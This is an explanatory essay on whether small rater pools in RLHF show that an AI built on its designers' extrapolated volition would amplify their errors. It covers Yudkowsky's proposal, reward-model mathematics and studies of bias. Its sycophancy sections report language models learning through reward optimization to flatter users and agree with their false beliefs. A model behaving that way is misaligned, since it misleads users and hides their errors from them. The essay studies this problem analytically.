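# Do the Effects of Small Rater Pools Today Predict Amplified Error in Extrapolated Values?

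## Extrapolated volition, and how raters shape today's models

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they can do by predicting the next words in a vast body of text. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces the base model. A base model tends to reproduce whatever its text contained, including abuse and falsehoods, so developers train it further toward answers that people prefer. Much of this further training has relied on raters, who are paid to compare or score the model's outputs. There are far fewer raters than users, and the trained model can take on the raters' leanings. A "pool effect" is any difference in a trained model's behavior that comes from who the raters were or how they worked.

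Extrapolated volition is what a person would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more the person they wished to be. One older proposal is that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task, should aim at this. A superintelligence that acted only on its designers' extrapolated volition would start from the judgment of a small group, as a model trained on raters' choices does. People disagree about whether the effects of small rater pools on today's models are evidence that such a system would magnify its designers' mistakes.

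### Extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea with an example of two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. His decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B, because he chose A only to get the diamond. A helper who knows where the diamond is and gives him box A follows his request without helping him.

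That case is easy because Fred is wrong about a single fact and would admit it at once. In Yudkowsky's harder version, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and the question is how the code of a benevolent AI should look. Fred would need years of education to answer, and by then he might have given up much of what he now believes. To say what Fred "wants" here, someone has to specify a procedure that uses knowledge of his mind to estimate what the altered Fred would choose. Yudkowsky calls this procedure a "dynamic" and uses four phrases to describe the alterations it makes.

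"Knew more" is the diamond case. "Thought faster" also covers thinking longer and better. For example, a person who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would see and prefer a simpler way after another week's thought. "Were more the people we wished we were" deals with desires a person disowns. Fred decides to kill Steve and gives a public-spirited reason, but he actually hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred, so the dynamic would leave the murder out of his volition. "Had grown up farther together" means the dynamic should model people interacting, because people's views develop partly through argument and contact with others.

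Yudkowsky offered three rough measures of how far to trust the result:

- Spread is unpredictability. Whether Fred will want a banana tomorrow may depend on things that nobody can compute.
- Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse the banana if he got one and complain if he did not.
- Distance is the difficulty of explaining the volition to the person as they now are. At short distance Fred would agree as soon as he heard the explanation. At medium distance he would need long education and argument first. At long distance he could not understand it at all.

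High spread and muddle are reasons for caution. In the essay, a young AI that meets too much of either leaves the problem pending, calls a programmer or shuts down rather than guessing. Extrapolation can itself increase spread. If Fred has not settled what kind of person he would like to become, that one open question may change a very large number of his later wishes. However, none of the three measures directly detects error. If all members of a group held the same mistaken value and would keep it on reflection, the group would show little spread and no muddle.

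The next choice is whose volitions to extrapolate. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal on a website about alignment theory, calls this set of people the "extrapolation base". Yudkowsky wanted it to include all of humanity, with the AI acting where people's extrapolated wishes agree, which is why the proposal uses the word "coherent". He saw no reason why the programmers' votes should outweigh anyone else's. He asked what advice he would give to people whose values he abhorred, if they were building a superintelligence and honestly wished to avoid a disaster. He would tell them to distrust their present selves and include the whole world, so he took the same advice himself. He responded to the suggestion that an unusually wise minority might make a better base by arguing that even the best people might not be good enough without extrapolation,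 and that once the AI is extrapolating them it may as well extrapolate everyone.

Arbital adds a political reason for counting everybody now alive. People who expect their values to differ can still agree on this rule in advance, whereas a rule that counts only the builders gives everyone else cause to object. A reader's comment on the same page objects that equal weights would cut the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator, and so would be a poor way to secure their cooperation. The proposal does give the builders some special influence. Arbital describes a check in which the extrapolated volition of the project's contributors gets a yes-or-no vote on the result for humanity, and the 2004 essay considers a single human "Last Judge" with a similar power. The programmers also write the initial dynamic, and Yudkowsky accepted that different starting definitions of volition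 might settle at different endpoints.

Designer-only extrapolation bases the extrapolation only on the people who build the AI. Its defenders think this is acceptable because the designers' idealized selves would give other people their due if that is the right thing to do. This is the version that invites comparison with raters.

No one has built a system of either kind. The essay describes an aim but not a method, and Arbital rates the aim as far too difficult for any project's first advanced AI. Everything known about how a small group's errors carry over into a trained model therefore comes from ordinary language models.

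### Four steps from raters to behavior

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that a second model, built from raters' preferences, scores highly. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the process into four steps: comparison, aggregation, the reward model and policy training. The notation below follows *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), which surveys RLHF as a problem of combining many people's preferences.

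The process starts when a model generates two or more responses to a prompt and a rater marks the best one. Developers ask for comparisons because people recognize a good answer far more easily than they can define one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a bare choice between two responses may hide how strongly the rater preferred the winner.

When several raters have judged the same pair, developers aggregate the judgments, often by majority vote. Averaging more judgments reduces noise, which is error that varies independently from one judgment to the next, such as a tired rater's slip. Averaging within a group doesn't remove shared bias, because that pushes the group's judgments the same way. Halpern and colleagues observe that standard methods treat raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common truth. When raters disagree because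 their values differ, the aggregation method determines whose values prevail. Majority vote, for example, records a 60 to 40 split the same way as a unanimous judgment.

Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each response y a numerical score r(y). The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry formula, which ties the difference between two scores to the chance that a rater prefers one response to the other:

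P(y preferred to y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wider gap in scores brings the probability closer to one. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as likely as possible under the formula. Halpern and colleagues show that in the ideal case of unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible reward model, the scores rank responses by how often a randomly drawn rater would prefer each one to a randomly drawn alternative. This is the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that tends to favor an answer nobody much dislikes over one that divides the voters. In practice the comparisons are sparse, so the reward model also has to extend the raters' choices to prompts they never saw and to users who may not resemble them.

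The last step is policy training. A policy, written π, is the language model considered as a rule that assigns probabilities to responses. Developers adjust it to maximize

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

The second term is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the base model. A large β weakens this penalty and so increases optimization pressure, meaning that training favors the highest-scoring responses over those that were likely beforehand. If training reached the exact optimum, the new probability of each response would be proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β r(y)).

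A calculation with this result shows how a bias can grow. Suppose the base model gives two responses equal probability and the public would divide evenly between them, but a small pool of raters prefers one of them, y, by 60 to 40. If developers keep that proportion in the data, the reward model scores y higher by ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. At β = 1 the trained model produces y 60% of the time, which matches the raters' preference. At β = 5 the figure is 88%, and at β = 10 it is 98%. An error is amplified when it is larger in the model's behavior than in the raters' judgments. Halpern and colleagues warn in general terms that errors that look minor in the reward model can become large once developers optimize against it.

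The lean toward y comes from the size of the pool, but its growth comes from optimization pressure, which would have amplified a 60–40 lean in the entire public just as much. The base model also limits the change. If it had favored the other response by nine to one, the same raters at β = 5 would have raised y from 10% to only 46%.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes RLHF in commercial systems as a continuing process in which developers revise the preference data, reward models and safety policies. If someone notices a bias in one round, developers can correct it in the next.

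### From raters to written specifications

By 2026, written documents and AI systems that apply them had taken over part of the raters' work. In Constitutional AI, people write down principles and a language model judges which responses fit them. When Anthropic announced a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it said it uses the document at various stages of training. Claude generates training material from the constitution, including rankings of possible responses like those raters produce in the comparison step. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) turns the same constitution into a reward model by breaking it into behavioral criteria, scoring each one separately and using AI feedback to set their initial weights.

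The narrow group at the start of the process is then often the people who wrote the text. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) names five people on its title page, two of them as lead authors, along with several Claude models and many other contributors. One of the lead authors, Joe Carlsmith (2026), speaking for himself at Yale Law School, acknowledged that very few people write such documents at present, though with input from across their organizations. OpenAI draws on a somewhat larger group for its equivalent, the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of people have contributed text, any employee can propose changes, and public comments have led to many revisions.

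A specification describes intended behavior, and training may fall short of it. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganized the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that the company admitted its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version. The AI judge is another source of error because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes, it may bring biases of its own to its rankings.

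Writing a principle down also doesn't guarantee that anyone has thought it through. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that most people will agree an AI should "respect autonomy" without having a settled view, and that two equivalent wordings of one principle may get different levels of support.

The shift brings current practice closer to designer-only extrapolation in one respect, because the people whose judgment counts are now more often the developer's own staff, who explain their reasons at length. But they still write down what they think today, and the process includes no attempt to work out what they would think if they knew more.

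### What a rater's mistake would show about designers

How much we can learn about designers from a rater's mistake depends on the rater's role. Coyne distinguishes three roles, which he calls extension, evidence and authority, and argues that developers rarely make clear which one they intend.

Under extension, raters apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. Designers should therefore choose raters who agree with them, test them against answers the designers have supplied, and overrule them freely. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022. Its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences" and tended to reject rater applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Raters err here when they fail to copy the designers' judgment. Such errors reveal nothing about the designers' values, and designer-only extrapolation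 would avoid them because it would not use raters. The raters' successes are more informative, because if they did copy the designers well, any bias that outsiders find in the trained model is probably the designers' own.

Raters can instead supply evidence about something the designers do not already know, such as whether a stated dose of a drug is correct or whether a community finds an expression offensive. Designers should look for expertise on factual questions, but to learn what a community believes they need a pool that resembles the community, or people who know it well. They would be irrational to discard an answer merely because it differs from their own. Coyne places Anthropic's early RLHF research here, since its crowdworkers could interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and the researchers did not filter them by agreement. In this role, a rater's error is a failure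 to find the truth, and it is relevant to designers only to the extent that they would fail for the same reason. Designers might avoid errors caused by haste, but they may well share the raters' ignorance of how other people live, even though the "knew more" condition in extrapolated volition is supposed to correct that ignorance.

In the third role, raters have the authority to settle how the system should behave because of whom they represent. Coyne compares such a pool to a small legislature. It has standing only if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to be bound by them, and agreement among the members is no test of quality. The pool can be badly composed however carefully each member judges. The same objection applies to designer-only extrapolation, and longer reflection would not answer it because it would not make the designers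 representative. But the objection concerns legitimacy, and is not by itself a reason to predict that the system would behave badly.

In practice these roles are hard to tell apart. InstructGPT's raters had instructions to ensure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, and Coyne points out that such wording leaves a rater unsure whether to follow company policy, a private view or the community's standards. A researcher who measures a pool effect may therefore be unable to tell which kind of error produced it. The source of an error is clearer with written specifications. On Coyne's analysis, designers who choose the principles put their own preferences into the system, while the AI that applies the principles relies on pretraining to interpret their wording. A mistaken principle is therefore the designers' mistake from the start, which makes specifications a closer precedent for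 designer-only extrapolation than most rater pools are.

### The disputed inference

The argument from present models to a future superintelligence has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When a small pool of raters supplies the judgments, its shared biases appear in the trained model.
2. Training enlarges those biases on the way from judgment to behavior.
3. Designer-only extrapolation is similar in the relevant way: it begins with a small group's judgments and applies strong optimization pressure to what it derives from them.
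4. Therefore a superintelligence built on designer-only extrapolation would probably amplify its designers' idiosyncratic errors, meaning the shared biases peculiar to a small group that a broader group would not have.

Because this is an argument from analogy, its premises could all be roughly true and still support the conclusion only weakly. Most of the disagreement is about premise 3 and concerns four differences between today's training and extrapolation. Raters are paid to do a task that others set. They judge quickly, whereas extrapolation is meant to represent long reflection. Pretraining gives today's models a broad human background, which may offset a narrow pool of raters. Finally, the public can see a released model's faults and press for their correction.

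## The view that rater bias today predicts amplified error

One view largely accepts the argument from raters to designers. It assumes only that a few people who work for the same company, and who may have similar educations and friends, share some mistakes that a broader group would not make. This can be true even if designers are no worse than other people.

The case rests on measurements of pool effects and on a mathematical account of how optimization enlarges a bias.

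### Forty contractors and sixty groups

Rater pools can be small. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, describes a team of about 40 contractors whom OpenAI hired through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. Most spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. They had done well on a screening test that OpenAI designed to find people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful outputs. Two raters agreed about which output was better 72.6% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

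Some of the disagreement between raters is noise. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), using the most common answer from three raters instead of a single rater's answer raised agreement with the researchers' judgments from 72% to 77%. But this could not have removed any bias that the raters and researchers shared.

OpenAI also checked whether InstructGPT had merely learned its own raters' preferences. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had warned that this could happen, because training rewards a model for exploiting quirks of the labeling process, and the same raters would then rate it highly. So OpenAI hired a second set of raters who had produced none of the training data. These raters also greatly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it started from. In another test, the researchers divided their raters into five groups and trained reward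 models on four of them. The reward models correctly predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters they had been trained on.

The difference of under three points roughly measures how much the reward models had learned about particular raters, and its small size seems to count against the view. But because both sets of raters came from the same vendors, the test could detect the quirks of individuals but would have missed a leaning common to the kind of people who take this work. Similarly, a second team of designers hired from the same few companies as the first might well endorse the first team's values, but that would be little evidence of what outsiders would think.

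To find a leaning of this wider kind, researchers need a standard from outside the labeling industry. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) used opinion polls in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. They turned 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research's surveys of Americans into prompts and recorded the probability that each of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs assigned to each answer. They compared the models' answers with those of the US public and 60 demographic groups. Their similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit for nearby answers, so "a fair amount" counts as closer to "a great deal" than "not at all" does.

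Every one of the 60 groups was closer to the general public than any of the models was. Tuning on human feedback had not brought the models closer. The scores below compare davinci, an OpenAI base model, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback.

| Survey respondents | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
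| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base model was nearly as close to very conservative people as to liberals, and closer to poor people than to rich ones. The tuned model was further from all four groups, but the distance had grown least for liberals and the rich. It was clearly closer to liberals than to very conservative people, and closer to rich people than to poor ones.

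The groups best represented after tuning resemble the raters in the InstructGPT paper, who were mostly young and had college degrees. Santurkar and colleagues noted the resemblance but would not conclude that the raters had caused the shift, because OpenAI has not published the data or the rater pool behind its commercial models. Two of their other results weaken the link. AI21's tuned model had much the same leanings as the base models, so feedback does not always produce such a shift. People over 65 were poorly represented by every model, including base models that no rater had influenced, so the fact that OpenAI's pool contained almost nobody of that age cannot be the whole explanation.

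Santurkar and colleagues' most useful result for the amplification argument is that text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer to most questions, although people disagree even within a political group. For example, its approval rating for Joe Biden was above 99%. On contentious topics, its answers matched the most common view among liberals and moderates and did not reflect the other views in those groups. A majority view had become nearly unanimous, as one would expect from strong optimization pressure. But they compared finished commercial models, so they could not vary that pressure.

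### Training on one group's feedback

If raters' leanings enter a model through the reward model, they should be visible there before any policy training. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, therefore used seven openly available reward models to score answers to 493 of the Pew questions and compared the results with the same 60 groups. How closely a reward model matched people in general depended mainly on the model, but the ranking of groups by how closely it matched them varied much less. The average rank correlation between two reward models was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. The rankings were most similar for income groups (0.91) and almost unrelated for citizenship (0.05).

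Reward models have common leanings, but the raters may not be the cause. The seven models were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. That profile doesn't fit OpenAI's contractors well and is closer to the lower-income, moderate one that Santurkar and colleagues found in base models. Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, so the leanings could come from pretraining. Elle also found social stereotypes in the reward models, but these differed from one model to another.

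Training the same model on different people's feedback can settle the question of cause. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to prompts on gender-related subjects, scoring them from 1 to 5 for toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and emotional awareness. Men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. However, when the researchers tested the effects of gender, age, politics and ethnicity on all five scores, only seven of the twenty effects were statistically significant. Politics, for instance, had no significant effect on ratings of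 toxicity.

They then trained seven language models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups, using direct preference optimization, a method that adjusts a language model to fit preference data without building a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the results, and its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time. Models trained on liberals' ratings were about 5 percentage points more emotionally aware than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on White and Black participants' ratings differed by about the same amount. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 points less toxic than those trained on men's. In each case, the group that had judged the original responses more harshly produced the better model.

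This is good evidence for the first premise, that a group's shared biases appear in the trained model. It also suggests that the effects are modest and confined to the subject people rated. Models trained on women's ratings of toxicity did not differ significantly in emotional awareness from those trained on men's, and neither liberals' nor White participants' ratings of emotional awareness significantly affected toxicity. This makes a narrow pool less worrying in current training, but it is less reassuring about designer-only extrapolation, where the designers' judgment would be the starting point on every subject.

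An informal experiment looked for rater leanings that spread beyond the subjects of the training data and found none. The experimenters trained four versions of a very small model (half a billion parameters), each on the preferences of people from one country, either the United States, Britain, Chile or Mexico. The training conversations covered only neutral subjects. No version came reliably closer to its own country's answers on opinion surveys than to other countries' answers, though the American and British versions differed slightly in punctuation and formatting. With about 600 preference pairs per country, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

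Demographic groups may also be the wrong thing to measure. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, collected 45,000 judgments of qualities such as offensiveness and politeness from 1,484 people who matched the US population in sex, age and race, and found that people's backgrounds significantly influenced their judgments. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, combined some of those judgments with other datasets and trained Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, to predict how a particular person would rate a particular text. Some versions received the person's age, gender, race and education, and others received only an identifying number. For people whose other ratings were in the training data, the background details helped a little and the number helped much more. For new people, neither improved on predictions from the text alone.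 The details had mostly helped with people whose combination of traits was unique and therefore identified them individually.

This null result makes it hard to infer a pool's biases from its demographics, but it does not make small groups more accurate. Suppose each person's leaning on some question typically differs from the population average by an amount s, independently of everyone else's. The average of n people then differs from the population average by about s/√n, which is 0.16s for 40 raters and 0.45s for five designers. In a group of five, individual leanings do not cancel well, so the group can have an idiosyncratic error even if its members have nothing in common.

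### The effect of instructions and methods

Some pool effects come from how raters work and would appear whoever the raters were. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, listed factors such as the cannonball's weight, and only then mentioned that the pumpkin might break. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* suggests that raters may have favored hedged answers because OpenAI had instructed them to reward humility about what one knows. The reward model would then have learned to favor hedging too.

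The researchers suspected that the instructions led to this fault, and they called for more study of how instructions affect a model. If they were right, forty other people with the same instructions would have produced much the same fault. This is also the closest thing in this evidence to a designer's mistake passing into a model. The principle was sensible in general, but training applied it to easy questions, where it became a fault.

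How ratings are combined can matter more than who gave them. Ali and colleagues trained models on the same toxicity ratings in several ways and measured how far toxicity fell compared with an untrained model. Keeping every individual rating reduced the toxicity score by 0.242, while taking a majority vote reduced it by 0.158. That gap of 0.084 is more than twice the 0.035 gap between women's and men's feedback. Using a yes-or-no scale instead of a five-point one also made more difference than the raters' gender. Keeping only the responses on which all raters agreed worked worst, reducing toxicity by just 0.039, though it also discarded most of the data.

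A few engineers make these choices, usually without thinking of them as value judgments. Designer-only extrapolation would involve similar choices, because programmers would have to write the initial dynamic. A defender of the view can therefore argue that a small group's errors could get in through both the designers' own values and the procedure they write to extrapolate those values.

### How optimization enlarges a bias

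The experiments on different groups of raters did not vary optimization pressure, so they show that raters' leanings enter a model but not how those leanings grow. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when such leanings grow. Their proof covers sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, and any other measurable behavior in a response.

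For a single prompt, the policy that RLHF would reach at its exact optimum is, in full,

π_β(y) = π_base(y) × e^(β r(y)) / Z

Here Z is the average of e^(β r(y)) over the base model's responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this policy is the best possible, rearrange the formula to give the reward:

r(y) = (1/β) × [ln(π_β(y) / π_base(y)) + ln Z]

Putting this expression into the training objective turns the value of any policy π into

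(1/β) ln Z − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π_β)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the other term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_β, so π_β is the only optimal policy.

Now let g(y) be 1 if a response shows the behavior in question and 0 if it does not. Write E for an average over the base model's responses. The behavior's frequency before training is E[g], and its frequency after training is E[g e^(βr)] / Z. Since Z is E[e^(βr)], the change is

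E[g e^(βr)] / E[e^(βr)] − E[g] = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

A behavior becomes more common exactly when its covariance with the weight e^(βr) is positive, meaning that the base model's responses that show the behavior tend to have higher weights. This can happen even if raters don't want the behavior. For example, if hedged answers tend to be polite and accurate, and raters reward politeness and accuracy, hedging will increase as well.

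For a behavior that is either present or absent, the change in its share of responses simplifies to p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z. Here p is the behavior's share of the base model's responses, m₁ is the average weight of the responses that show it, and m₀ is the average weight of those that do not. When β is small, the change is roughly βp(1 − p) times the difference in average reward, so the type of response with the higher average reward becomes more common. The factor p(1 − p) keeps the change small when the base model almost always or almost never shows the behavior, unless the pressure is strong.

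Shapira and colleagues traced the difference in reward to the raters' choices in comparisons where one response agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. Only these comparisons can make the rewards of the two types differ. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula and the reward model has unlimited data, the average reward gap equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response in these comparisons. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that they prefer it and the chance that they do not.

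### A worked example with flattery

Suppose raters prefer a flattering answer to a frank one in 62% of pairs. The reward gap is the log-odds of that preference, ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5. Suppose also that the base model flatters 20% of the time and that reward is constant within each type of answer. The odds of flattery are then 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, before training, and training multiplies them by e^(0.5β).

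| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 29% |
| 4 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 10 | 148 | 97% |

The raters' mild preference for flattery has produced a model that flatters almost all the time. Each unit of β multiplies the model's odds of flattering by 1.65, which is the raters' own odds of preferring flattery. Training at β = 4 therefore has the same effect as consulting the raters four times and treating their answers as four independent pieces of evidence. But a bias the raters share is the same every time, so counting it again only adds to the model's confidence. Repeated counting would be reasonable if their errors were independent, since independent errors tend to cancel.

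The value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. A company's β alone is therefore not enough to find its bias in the table.

Developers can also apply pressure without training by using best-of-N, which means sampling N responses and keeping the one with the highest reward. A response is kept only if the other N − 1 score no higher. The probability of this is U^(N−1), where U is the share of the base model's responses that score no higher than it does. Shapira and colleagues show that, ignoring ties, best-of-N changes the behavior's frequency by N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)). In the example, best-of-N returns a flattering answer whenever at least one of the N samples is flattering. This happens with probability 1 − 0.8^N, which is 59% for four samples and 97% for sixteen.

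The size of the raters' preference does not affect this calculation. If raters chose flattery in only 51% of pairs, flattering answers would still have the higher reward, and best-of-N would favor them just as much. This is alarming for someone worried about designers, because a system that always takes the top-scoring option can turn a barely detectable leaning into its usual behavior.

However, stronger pressure does not always increase a bias. Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample in which a few excellent unbiased answers eventually outweigh the biased ones. Suppose 20% of answers are flattering and each earns a reward of 1, while one frank answer in ten earns 2 and the rest earn 0. Flattery has the higher average reward, and at β = 1 its share rises to 29%. But the exponential weight increasingly favors the highest rewards as β grows, and at β = 3 the share of flattery falls to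 11%. Whether pressure enlarges an error can therefore depend on how good the best answers without that error are, even if they are rare.

Raters can also prefer flattery in most comparisons without giving it a higher average reward. Suppose that nine in ten flattering answers each beat a frank answer 70% of the time, but the tenth is so absurd that it wins only once in 10,000 comparisons. Flattery then wins 63% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning are slightly negative because the rare heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins. Weak optimization would therefore reduce flattery. So knowing what a group of raters prefers in most comparisons is not enough to be sure whether training would increase or reduce it.

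### Evidence from sycophancy

There is some evidence that real raters favor agreement. In a 2024 analysis of preference data, cited by Shapira and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. The same raters may favor agreement with users who hold opposite opinions, so this is not a bias toward one side of a debate.

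Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models have the same preference, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that the answer is probably yes. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate, then scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The supportive responses had the higher average reward for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. This proportion was similar for three reward models, though the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

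They next tested whether these scores predicted the effect of optimization. They divided the prompts by whether agreement or correction had the higher average reward, then applied best-of-N to a different language model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had the higher reward and fell on the others. They also compared one model before and after reinforcement learning and found it more sycophantic overall afterward.

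These results support the theorem's main prediction, but part of the reward gap may reflect style. The instructions may have made the agreeing responses more encouraging in tone, and the researchers did not control for length or strength of sentiment. The proof also assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization, which no real system has. For most of the prompts, the reward favored correction, so optimization would have made the model more truthful, though training can enlarge one error while reducing others.

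A more serious problem for the view is that sycophancy is probably not peculiar to small groups. A thousand people chosen at random might enjoy agreement as much as forty contractors do, and a model trained on their ratings would then be just as flattering. The evidence on sycophancy therefore supports the second premise, that training enlarges biases, but does not show that small groups have more bias to enlarge. For that, defenders of the view also need Ali and colleagues' comparison of groups and the arithmetic of averaging.

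Shapira and colleagues also make an untested conjecture that bears more directly on designers. Raters may favor an answer because it supports the user, but they may also favor it because they share the user's mistaken belief. If so, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. Designer-only extrapolation has a similar feature, since the same people choose the question put to the AI and supply the judgment on which the answer is based. If they shared a mistaken belief, nobody in the process would be likely to mark down an answer that reflected it.

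The same difficulty affects the remedy. Shapira and colleagues show that developers can prevent sycophancy from growing by subtracting a penalty from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief. In the flattery example, a penalty of 0.5, equal to the reward gap, would hold flattery at 20% however large β became. To apply the penalty, developers must detect agreement reliably and already know that the user is wrong. They can know this when the question is whether muscle turns into fat, but designers who all held the same mistaken value would not know which responses to penalize.

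### What would correspond to β

Even if small groups have idiosyncratic errors and RLHF would enlarge them, a defender who applies this to designer-only extrapolation still has to find something in it that plays the same role as β. Developers choose β in RLHF, but Yudkowsky's account of extrapolation contains no such number.

Errors might be amplified when the AI acts. A superintelligence that had worked out its designers' extrapolated volition might search an enormous range of possible actions for the one that best satisfied that volition. This would resemble best-of-N with a huge N, and a small error in the values could determine which action the AI chose. But the comparison applies only to errors that remain after extrapolation, and it applies equally to an AI that extrapolates the volition of all humanity. Anyone using it against designer-only extrapolation in particular would have to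 show that the designers' idiosyncratic errors survive extrapolation.

Extrapolation might itself enlarge errors. People often accept arguments because the conclusions suit what they already believe. If the simulated designers did this too, each round of reflection would count the same bias again, much as each unit of β counts the raters' preference again, and the designers might become certain of something they had only leaned toward at the start. Yet the conditions "knew more" and "thought faster" are supposed to have the opposite effect. New facts and better arguments should make mistaken conclusions less likely, in which case further reflection would shrink an error, just as best-of-N reduced sycophancy where the reward favored correction. To complete the argument, a defender would have to say how extrapolation weights the conclusions a person might reach and show that the designers'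 errors covary positively with that weight.

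## The view that extrapolation would remove the errors raters make

The opposing view is that RLHF and extrapolation use a small group's judgments differently. RLHF trains a model toward the judgments people recorded, including their mistakes. Extrapolation would treat the same judgments as evidence of what those people would want once they had seen their mistakes. Any error they would disown should then disappear before the AI acts, so optimization pressure could not amplify it.

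If this view is right, we can learn little about designers from the effects of rater pools. Its proponents take their account of extrapolation from Yudkowsky. Some also conclude that designers who care about everyone need to extrapolate only their own values, though Yudkowsky rejected this idea.

### A judgment as target and as evidence

Suppose a rater compares two answers to the question of what share of the world's one-year-olds have had a vaccination. One says flatly that it is about 20%. The other says that it is probably over 80%, though this depends on the vaccine. The second answer is right, but the rater chooses the first because they think the world is worse than it is. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, cite survey evidence that typical people in rich countries underestimate how many children have had vaccinations. They add that raters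 without expertise treat confidence, fluency and length as signs of quality, so the false answer's confidence would also help it here.

An example with invented numbers shows what each process does with this choice. Suppose the rater gives an answer one point for being true and 0.2 points for sounding confident, and thinks the first answer has a 70% chance of being the true one.

| | Confident false answer | Cautious true answer |
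|---|---|---|
| With the rater's present beliefs | 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 | 0.3 |
| With the false belief corrected | 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 | 1 |
| With the liking for confidence removed as well | 0 | 1 |

RLHF works from the first row, because raters record only their choices. Hiring more raters with the same belief would only measure their mistaken preference more precisely. Extrapolation would correct the belief but keep what the rater cares about, which is mostly truth, so the preference would reverse. The rater's liking for confident answers is harder to classify. If the rater values confidence only as a sign of accuracy, the liking should disappear once the rater knows which answer is accurate. If the rater simply enjoys confident answers, the liking will remain unless the rater would rather not have it.

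The choice alone does not show which row is right to use. Another rater might pick the 20% answer because it suits their politics, and might still prefer it after learning the truth. To tell these raters apart, an AI needs to know why they chose as they did. Yudkowsky therefore imagined giving it a readout of the person's brain state or an approximate model of their mind. Developers could take a small step toward this by asking raters what they would prefer if a particular belief were false. Kazeev and Phan consider this a real but partial improvement, because people's existing beliefs may distort their answers and accuracy would still depend on what people prefer.

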